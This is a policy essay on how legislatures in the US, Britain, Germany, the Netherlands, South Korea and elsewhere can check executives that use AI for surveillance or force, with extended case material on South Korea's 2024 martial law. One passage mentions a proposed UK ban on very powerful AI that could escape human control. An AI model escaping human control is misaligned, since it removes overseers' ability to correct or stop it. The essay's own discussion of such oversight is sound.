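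Congress has the least power over money it has already provided. The 2025 budget law gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion, and the department had legally committed $148.5 billion of it by the end of September 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. The administration wants another $350 billion through the same kind of law. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, objected in April that such funding "bypasses the annual appropriations process", as quoted in The Cipher Brief. Republicans can pass it without Democratic votes only until 3 January 2027. If they do, the new Congress will start without one of its best sources of leverage.

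### Revenue from a state-owned AI company

A government that owned an AI company might not need Congress's money. Suppose the government owned half of the company, as Senator Sanders has proposed, and the company paid out $50 billion in profit. The government would receive $25 billion, more than twice the FBI's yearly budget of roughly $11 billion.

An old law requires officials who receive money for the government to put it in the Treasury, but Congress can make exceptions and often has. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, pays for its work with revenue from its sales. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of a consumer-protection agency that draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. A statute creating a state AI company could likewise let the company keep and spend its revenue indefinitely.

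The risk remains if the government only buys shares in an ordinary company. The company's earnings do not become public money until it pays a dividend. Officials with seats on the board could ask the company to build a data centre for the police or give an agency free use of a model, and no money would pass through the Treasury.

An executive can use outside money to get around a spending ban, as the Reagan administration did. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied using money from foreign governments, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. The president's defenders argued that the ban did not apply to the council because it was not an intelligence agency.

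A statute should therefore send all dividends, licence fees and proceeds from share sales to the Treasury, and bar any office from spending them without a yearly appropriation. It should count free or discounted AI services as spending. The company would still need to buy chips and pay staff without a vote on every purchase, so Congress could set a yearly ceiling on its operating costs. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require notice to Congress of debt and equity investments. Such notice would help Congress learn of a stake but would not settle who may spend the income from it.

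### Appointments, findings and prosecutions

The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees until the president complies. In 1973 senators made Elliot Richardson promise to appoint a special prosecutor for Watergate before they confirmed him as attorney general. Five months later President Nixon ordered him to dismiss the prosecutor. Richardson resigned, another official carried out the order, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

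Refusing to confirm nominees works less well when a president is content with acting officials, who can generally serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no Senate-confirmed director from January 2017 through the end of 2025, but the agency kept growing. The Senate also cannot withdraw its consent from someone already in office.

A public finding is a committee's or chamber's statement of what officials did and which law they broke. It can't compel anyone, but employees and suppliers will find it harder to claim later that they thought the system was lawful. That matters most to the officers who approve payments, because federal law makes them personally liable for illegal ones. They can ask GAO for a decision before they pay.

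Any committee can refer evidence to the Justice Department, which may ignore it. A later attorney general could still bring charges, unless the president has pardoned the officials involved. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts.

Hearings can spoil a prosecution. Congress gave Oliver North, who helped run the Contra operation, limited immunity in return for his testimony. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses. Committees should consult prosecutors before offering immunity, unless they think the public needs the facts more than it needs a conviction.

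### Impeachment

The House can impeach a president, a cabinet secretary or another senior official by a simple majority. The Senate then holds a trial and needs two-thirds of the members present to convict, or 67 if everyone attends. Conviction removes the official at once. The president cannot veto or pardon it, and in 1993 the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review how the Senate conducts the trial.

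Congress can impeach and try a president quickly. The House impeached Donald Trump on 13 January 2021, a week after the attack on the Capitol, and his Senate trial ended 31 days later. Fifty-seven senators voted to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds majority. By the end of 2025 the Senate had convicted only eight people in impeachment trials, all of them judges.

Impeaching the official who runs an AI system may be more realistic than impeaching the president, because senators from the president's party would not have to remove their own leader. But the president could replace a convicted agency head with someone who keeps the system running. In November 2026, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had neither committed to impeachment nor ruled it out, and few of his colleagues were eager for it, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*.

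### Illustration: a banned surveillance system in January 2027

Suppose Congress bans agencies from using AI without a warrant to build profiles of people in the United States from purchased data. On Monday 11 January 2027, ICE switches on a system that builds these profiles without warrants. Its lawyers claim that the president's duty to protect the border overrides the ban. That afternoon, an employee tells a House committee about the system.

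Within a day, the committee can publish its finding and demand that ICE preserve its logs. Its chair can write to the supplier and to the officers who approve payments, quoting the ban and its penalties. The Senate's leaders can stop scheduling votes on the department's nominees. Congress can do all of this alone, but the system will keep running unless an officer refuses a payment, a technician refuses to run it, or the supplier withdraws. Trump's contractor order gives the supplier a reason to hesitate, and if ICE has its own copy of the model, the supplier may be unable to stop ICE from using it.

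Within a month, the House can hold hearings, pass a bill cutting off funding for the system and impeach the head of ICE. A Senate trial could finish by mid-February. But the bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and conviction would need at least 11 Republican senators. The hearings should therefore try to show who is under surveillance. If the logs include gun owners and Republican donors as well as immigration lawyers, more Republicans may object. The committee may not get the logs in time, since ICE could refuse a subpoena and leave Congress to pursue contempt.

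Cutting off ICE's yearly budget would not stop the system. The 2025 budget law gave the agency about $75 billion that it can spend until September 2029. If the system costs $40 million a year, it would use about 0.05% of that sum each year. A government shutdown would not stop it either, because law-enforcement staff generally keep working when funding lapses. Congress would have to refuse money for something the president wants more, such as his missile-defence programme.

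Congress must decide on a full year's funding for the government by January 2028, which gives it time to bargain. It could offer to fund a presidential priority if ICE shuts down the system and lets GAO confirm the shutdown from the logs. By then, GAO could also have finished an audit, and a court might have ruled for people ICE detained. Officials would still have to carry out the ruling, and prosecutors might not act until a new president takes office in January 2029.

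If ICE says it has complied, the committee should check the supplier's bills and make sure the system is not still running under another name.

### When a majority misuses these powers

A hostile majority could use the same powers against a president who has obeyed the law. In February 2024 House Republicans impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, by 214 votes to 213, largely over how he had enforced immigration law. The Senate dismissed the charges without a full trial. Republicans say Democrats misused impeachment in a similar way when they first impeached Trump, and only one Republican senator voted to convict him. In 2023 one Republican senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up more than 400 military promotions for months because he objected to the Pentagon's policy on travel for abortions.

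A hostile majority could abuse its oversight powers in an AI dispute. It could demand logs to find embarrassing messages, cut off a lawful system because it worked well for the president, or threaten technicians with prosecution over a legal question on which judges disagree. Agencies might respond by keeping worse records or avoiding useful AI. CBS News reports that the Democrats who take over in January plan to investigate the Trump family's business dealings and construction projects in Washington, so the president's supporters may dismiss an AI inquiry as another attack.

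A committee can reduce this problem by settling the facts before it chooses a punishment. Staff shared by both parties, or GAO, could first report whether the system ran and what it did. The majority should then name the law that officials broke, withhold money from the responsible office rather than from unrelated services, and state what officials must do to get the money back. If the majority's demands keep growing after the agency has switched the system off, it is probably no longer trying to enforce the ban.

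The votes needed for each response also limit misuse. A majority alone can publish a finding or delay a nominee, and the damage from a mistake can usually be undone. Removing an elected president overrides the voters' choice, so the Constitution requires much wider agreement. That protection also lets a president with 34 loyal senators stay in office even after Congress has proved that he broke the law.

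## How oversight works in parliaments and other constitutions

An American president can stay in office with the support of 34 senators, but a prime minister needs a majority in parliament. In a parliamentary system, voters elect the legislature, and the party or coalition with a majority there forms the government. If the chamber passes a vote of no confidence, the government has to resign or call an election. In March 1979 the British government lost such a vote by 311 to 310, and then lost the election that followed.

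### Governments that control their own overseers

Members of a ruling party rarely vote to dismiss their government, because they would be removing their own leaders and might lose their own seats. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, and it has done so once, in 1982. A leader can also use a confidence vote to put pressure on critics in his own party. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to fight terrorism with a vote of confidence in himself, and won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. A government could do the same with a bill to authorise an AI surveillance system. Requiring the legislature's prior approval therefore restrains a prime minister with a secure majority much less than a president who faces a hostile Congress.

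Committees do most of the routine scrutiny, and the governing party usually has enough seats on them to block a summons or remove a criticism. Its members can also deny a committee a quorum by not attending. In July 2021, after journalists reported that Pegasus spyware had targeted phones in Hungary, the opposition chairman of the parliament's national security committee called a meeting. The governing party's members stayed away, so the committee lacked a quorum. The committee questioned the interior minister that November, but the record is classified until 2050.

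Parliaments get papers from a government more easily when it has no majority. In December 2018 the House of Commons found British ministers in contempt, by 311 votes to 293, for refusing to publish their full legal advice on Brexit. The ministers published it the next day. A government with a comfortable majority would probably have won that vote.

In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to open an inquiry, even if the majority objects. But an inquiry can fail to get secret documents. In 2016 the German Constitutional Court let the government withhold a list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given German intelligence, because disclosure could have damaged cooperation with the United States. The government had instead let a former judge read the list and report on it. A government that gets AI tools from a foreign agency could make the same argument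 for withholding the tools' instructions.

### South Korea's martial law

South Korea elects its president separately from its legislature, and in 2024 the opposition controlled the National Assembly. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, saying he had to root out "anti-state forces", according to The New Arab's *Ex-South Korea leader Yoon gets life in prison for insurrection* (2026). A military decree took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, placed the media under military control and threatened violators with arrest without a warrant.

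The constitution did not let the president suspend the Assembly. It also required him to end martial law if a majority of all 300 members demanded it, so 151 of them had to reach the chamber and vote.

Police blocked the gates, so the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, and other members climbed over the fence. Helicopters were bringing special forces, but officers controlling the capital's airspace held them back for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the mission. The first helicopter landed about 70 minutes before the Assembly voted. About 280 soldiers entered the grounds, and some broke windows to get into the building. Parliamentary staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

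Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly.

At about 1 a.m., 190 members, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. The soldiers began to leave, but Yoon did not lift martial law until about 4:30 a.m. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

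Yoon had by then become the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested and indicted (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. Judge Jee Kui-youn found that he had used soldiers and police to try to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time (Michigan Public, *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law*, 2026).

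In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation to hide this, destroying the document, and using his security service to resist arrest, according to ICTJ's *South Korea’s Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026). But in September an appeals court acquitted him of perjury, finding that he had probably meant to hold a cabinet meeting before the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

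Courts also found that Yoon sent drones over North Korea's capital in October 2024 to help create a pretext for martial law. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, because it treated two charges as one offence. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports that a ruling on his appeal against the life sentence is due in January.

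Courts also sentenced his former prime minister to 15 years in prison and his former defence minister to 30, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). The former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, received nine years on appeal. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that he had told one official to call in the person who handled exit bans and another to check how much room the prisons had.

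### What automated forces would change

Both of Park's instructions were for ordinary office work. An AI system with access to border and prison records could have done it in seconds, and no staff would have had to come in at midnight or wonder why. Automated air traffic control might have cleared the helicopters at once, giving the soldiers nearly two hours before the vote. Drones might have sealed the chamber before 151 members got in.

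Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either. In May 1980, South Korean troops enforced martial law by closing the Assembly and killing well over a hundred people in Gwangju. In Myanmar in February 2021, the army detained legislators hours before a new parliament was due to open. South Korean soldiers in 2024 may have hesitated partly because the plan was rushed and their orders were confusing. Well-designed machines could even be safer than soldiers who obey, if nobody could order the machines into a legislature.

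In July 2025 the Assembly changed the law to bar soldiers and police from its grounds under martial law unless the Speaker lets them in. Legislators should also have that rule built into automated forces, so that a drone cannot operate near the Assembly without a code from the Speaker's office. The defence ministry would then need another way to protect the building from a foreign attack.

Forethought proposes a cap on how much military AI one person may direct. The Korean case suggests that this cap would have to be very low in a capital city, because about 280 soldiers might have succeeded if they had moved faster and obeyed every order.

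Legislators also need a right to meet that the executive cannot suspend. In 2019 Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, had Parliament suspended for five weeks before the Brexit deadline, and the Supreme Court had to declare the suspension unlawful. The Commons still depends on ministers to ask for its recall during a recess. In Germany, a third of the Bundestag's members can require its president to call a meeting.

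A parliament could also let members vote from elsewhere when troops block the building. Attackers might then forge votes or imitate members on video, so each member should register a secure device in advance and confirm the vote to a clerk in person or through a separate channel. Forethought would fund secure communication and tools that show who made a message, but doubts that these would stop a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. In Seoul, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung used a live video to call people to the Assembly, which helped because the soldiers were reluctant to hurt them.

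### How Britain, Germany and the Netherlands check intelligence work

Britain divides this work between politicians and judges. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, who examine policy and spending. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the agencies, and judges working with the Commissioner review ministers' surveillance warrants.

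Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel consists of Bundestag members. The G10 Commission rules on intercepting communications in individual cases, and the Independent Control Council, staffed by former senior judges, rules on the foreign intelligence service's wider surveillance.

The Netherlands relies more on experts. A three-member board, the TIB, checks ministers' permissions before the intelligence services use their most intrusive powers. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) investigates what the services do afterwards and handles complaints.

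| | Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Ministers can withhold material from the committee, and current operations are mostly off limits; agencies must give the Commissioner what the work requires | The panel can demand files and question staff, but the government can withhold some material | The CTIVD can search the services' own systems |
| Appointment | The prime minister nominates committee members and each House votes; the prime minister appoints the Commissioner on senior judges' advice | The Bundestag elects the panel by a majority of all its members | The government appoints from the lower house's nominees |
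| Staff | The Cabinet Office has supplied the committee's; the Commissioner has inspectors and a technology panel | A permanent representative and supporting staff | Each body has its own secretariat |
| Power to stop an activity | The committee has none; the judges can refuse a warrant | The panel has none; the commission and council can reject surveillance | The TIB can block a permission; the CTIVD can halt some operations |

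Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee struggles when the government does not cooperate. It sent a report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020. After the December 2019 election, the government took seven months to set up a new committee. In 2025 the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, warned that it might have to stop work without more money. An investigation of frontier AI would also need specialists, and the government being investigated would decide whether to pay for them.

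The Commissioner's judges can block a warrant, but they depend on accurate applications. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years kept intercepted data in systems that did not meet the safeguards described to ministers and judges. An agency can also change how it analyses data without asking for a new warrant to collect it. For example, replacing a simple search tool with an AI model that infers people's politics could greatly increase the intrusion under the same warrant.

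In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A review by the lawyer David Anderson had explained that the agencies wanted such data partly to train machine-learning systems. They had a reasonable case, since models need training data and much of this material is already public. But combining public records creates the same risk of profiling as combining purchased ones.

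Germany's Constitutional Court addressed that danger in February 2023, when it rejected laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their databases automatically. It held that combining information the police already have can itself intrude on people's rights, and that self-learning systems pose particular risks. The German panel also has a political weakness, because a majority of the Bundestag elects its members and can keep opponents out. In June 2025 the Bundestag rejected candidates from the Left and from the Alternative for Germany, the largest opposition party. Many legislators did not trust the Alternative with secrets, but the same rule would let a government exclude honest critics.

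The CTIVD has published work directly relevant to AI. In 2022 it examined automated tools that search online sources, found that they could reach far more personal data than the drafters of the existing rules for open sources had anticipated, and called for better legal safeguards. That June its complaints department ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets after a complaint by the campaign group Bits of Freedom. Dutch law already forbids the services to take action against someone based solely on an automated analysis, though an official could satisfy that rule by approving every recommendation without much thought.

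The Dutch intelligence services complained that advance approval slowed their response to foreign hackers. A temporary law of 2024 relaxed some prior checks on operations against hostile states, and in return let the CTIVD, the services' oversight committee, stop ongoing operations, subject to appeal. This arrangement is promising for AI systems that change after approval, but it works only if the reviewers see each change as it happens and have enough technical staff to judge it.

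Expert bodies can learn facts that party politicians would never obtain, but they cannot dismiss a minister. A parliament therefore needs both experts and politicians to oversee the government. If the government ignores the experts' findings, they should be required to tell a committee that includes opposition members.

### Germany's vote on troops

The German government needs the Bundestag's consent before sending armed forces on operations abroad. The Constitutional Court established this in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government has to state the mission, area, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the proposal but cannot amend it. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must ask for consent without delay and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

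Britain has no law requiring Parliament to approve military action. In 2013 the Commons voted against military action in Syria by 285 to 272, and the government complied. In 2018 a later government joined air strikes there without first seeking the Commons' approval.

The German law needs updating for automated forces because it measures a deployment by the number of soldiers. A mandate for 300 soldiers could cover 300 infantry, or 300 operators with thousands of armed drones. The government should therefore also have to state how many autonomous weapons it will send, what they may attack and who can command them. A cyberattack launched from an office in Germany may not count as sending troops.

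The constitution has a stronger rule for emergencies at home. If the government uses the army against armed insurgents, it must stop when either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, which represents the states, demands it. Lawmakers could require every automated system to include a shutdown procedure that carries out such a vote, and require that someone outside the defence ministry control the trigger.

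### What European AI law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. Member states kept control of these matters because the EU's treaties make national security their responsibility. The Act does cover ordinary policing. It bans systems that use only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, and it normally requires a court or independent authority to approve live facial recognition in public places.

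The word "exclusively" matters for frontier models because they have many uses. If an army lends the police its target-recognition system, the Act applies to the police use. But a government could describe surveillance of a protest movement as national security and keep regulators away. The sign of this is a system that moves from the police to an intelligence agency while its users and targets stay the same.

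The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a convention on AI in which it asks governments to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it when protecting national security, although they must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that Britain, the United States and the EU have signed the convention, but that it has not yet entered into force.

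National parliaments therefore have to write the rules for military and intelligence agencies themselves. They should require agencies to tell an oversight body about every AI system they consider exempt, explain why, and report any transfer to another agency. The law should also say whether the military may use AI against people inside the country. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a minimum, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval and continuing supervision of bulk interception. But court rulings can come years after surveillance began, so they are a poor substitute for a statute that prevents it.

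### The British call for an AI bill

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, calls for a single AI bill and an independent regulator. Labour, the governing party, has only six of the committee's 12 seats because half the members come from the House of Lords. The committee can therefore criticise the government more easily, but it cannot make ministers act.

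The committee wants to ban some uses of AI and require approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. The regulator could keep a system off the market or order its withdrawal, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. However, Britain's data-protection regulator told the inquiry that the privacy problems, though complex, were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

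The proposals cover much of the state's own use of AI. The committee cites the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public, and *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds benefit-fraud detection and predictive policing. The proposals would do much less about the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The report's contents list includes a section on the duties of public bodies but none on defence or intelligence. The committee also wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention, so ministers could copy the convention's exclusions into British law.

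One recommendation could increase the executive's control. Developers would have to submit powerful new models to the AI Security Institute, a government body that now tests them by agreement. Compulsory testing would help the institute find dangerous abilities, but it would also give officials early access to every such model. The bill should forbid other departments to use a model during testing and let an outside auditor check the institute's logs. The committee would also prohibit very powerful AI that could escape human control. Taken literally, this ban could stop a government AGI project as well as a private one, unless ministers added an exemption for defence.

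The Human Rights Act already binds public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. But if an act of Parliament violates it, British courts can only declare the two incompatible, not strike the act down. Parliament then decides whether to change the act, so a government with a majority can keep it in force.

Ministers had two months to answer the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. Individual members have tried to legislate, most recently with an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but the government controls most of the Commons' time and such bills rarely pass without its support. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs have backed a separate call to regulate public-sector AI, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*. The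 call would have a better chance of succeeding if enough Labour MPs made their support for other government bills depend on it.

### Where the legislature has no independent power

In some countries the legislature has these powers in law but not in practice. China's constitution lets the National People's Congress question ministers and remove the president, but the Communist Party controls who can sit in it. In 2018 the Congress abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two. The army answers to the Party, which also supervises the courts and the anti-corruption inspectors. The courts and inspectors may punish an official who misuses AI against the leadership's wishes, but they cannot restrain the leadership.

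A new oversight committee would change little in China, because the Communist Party could choose the committee's members and ignore its reports. Foreign suppliers can refuse to sell surveillance systems to China, though it can build many of them itself. Journalists and exiles can also publish leaked documents.

A democracy can also move in this direction while its committees keep meeting. Warning signs include a ruling party that decides which opponents may stand for election, committees that never reject a request from the security services, and members who lose their seats after asking for documents.
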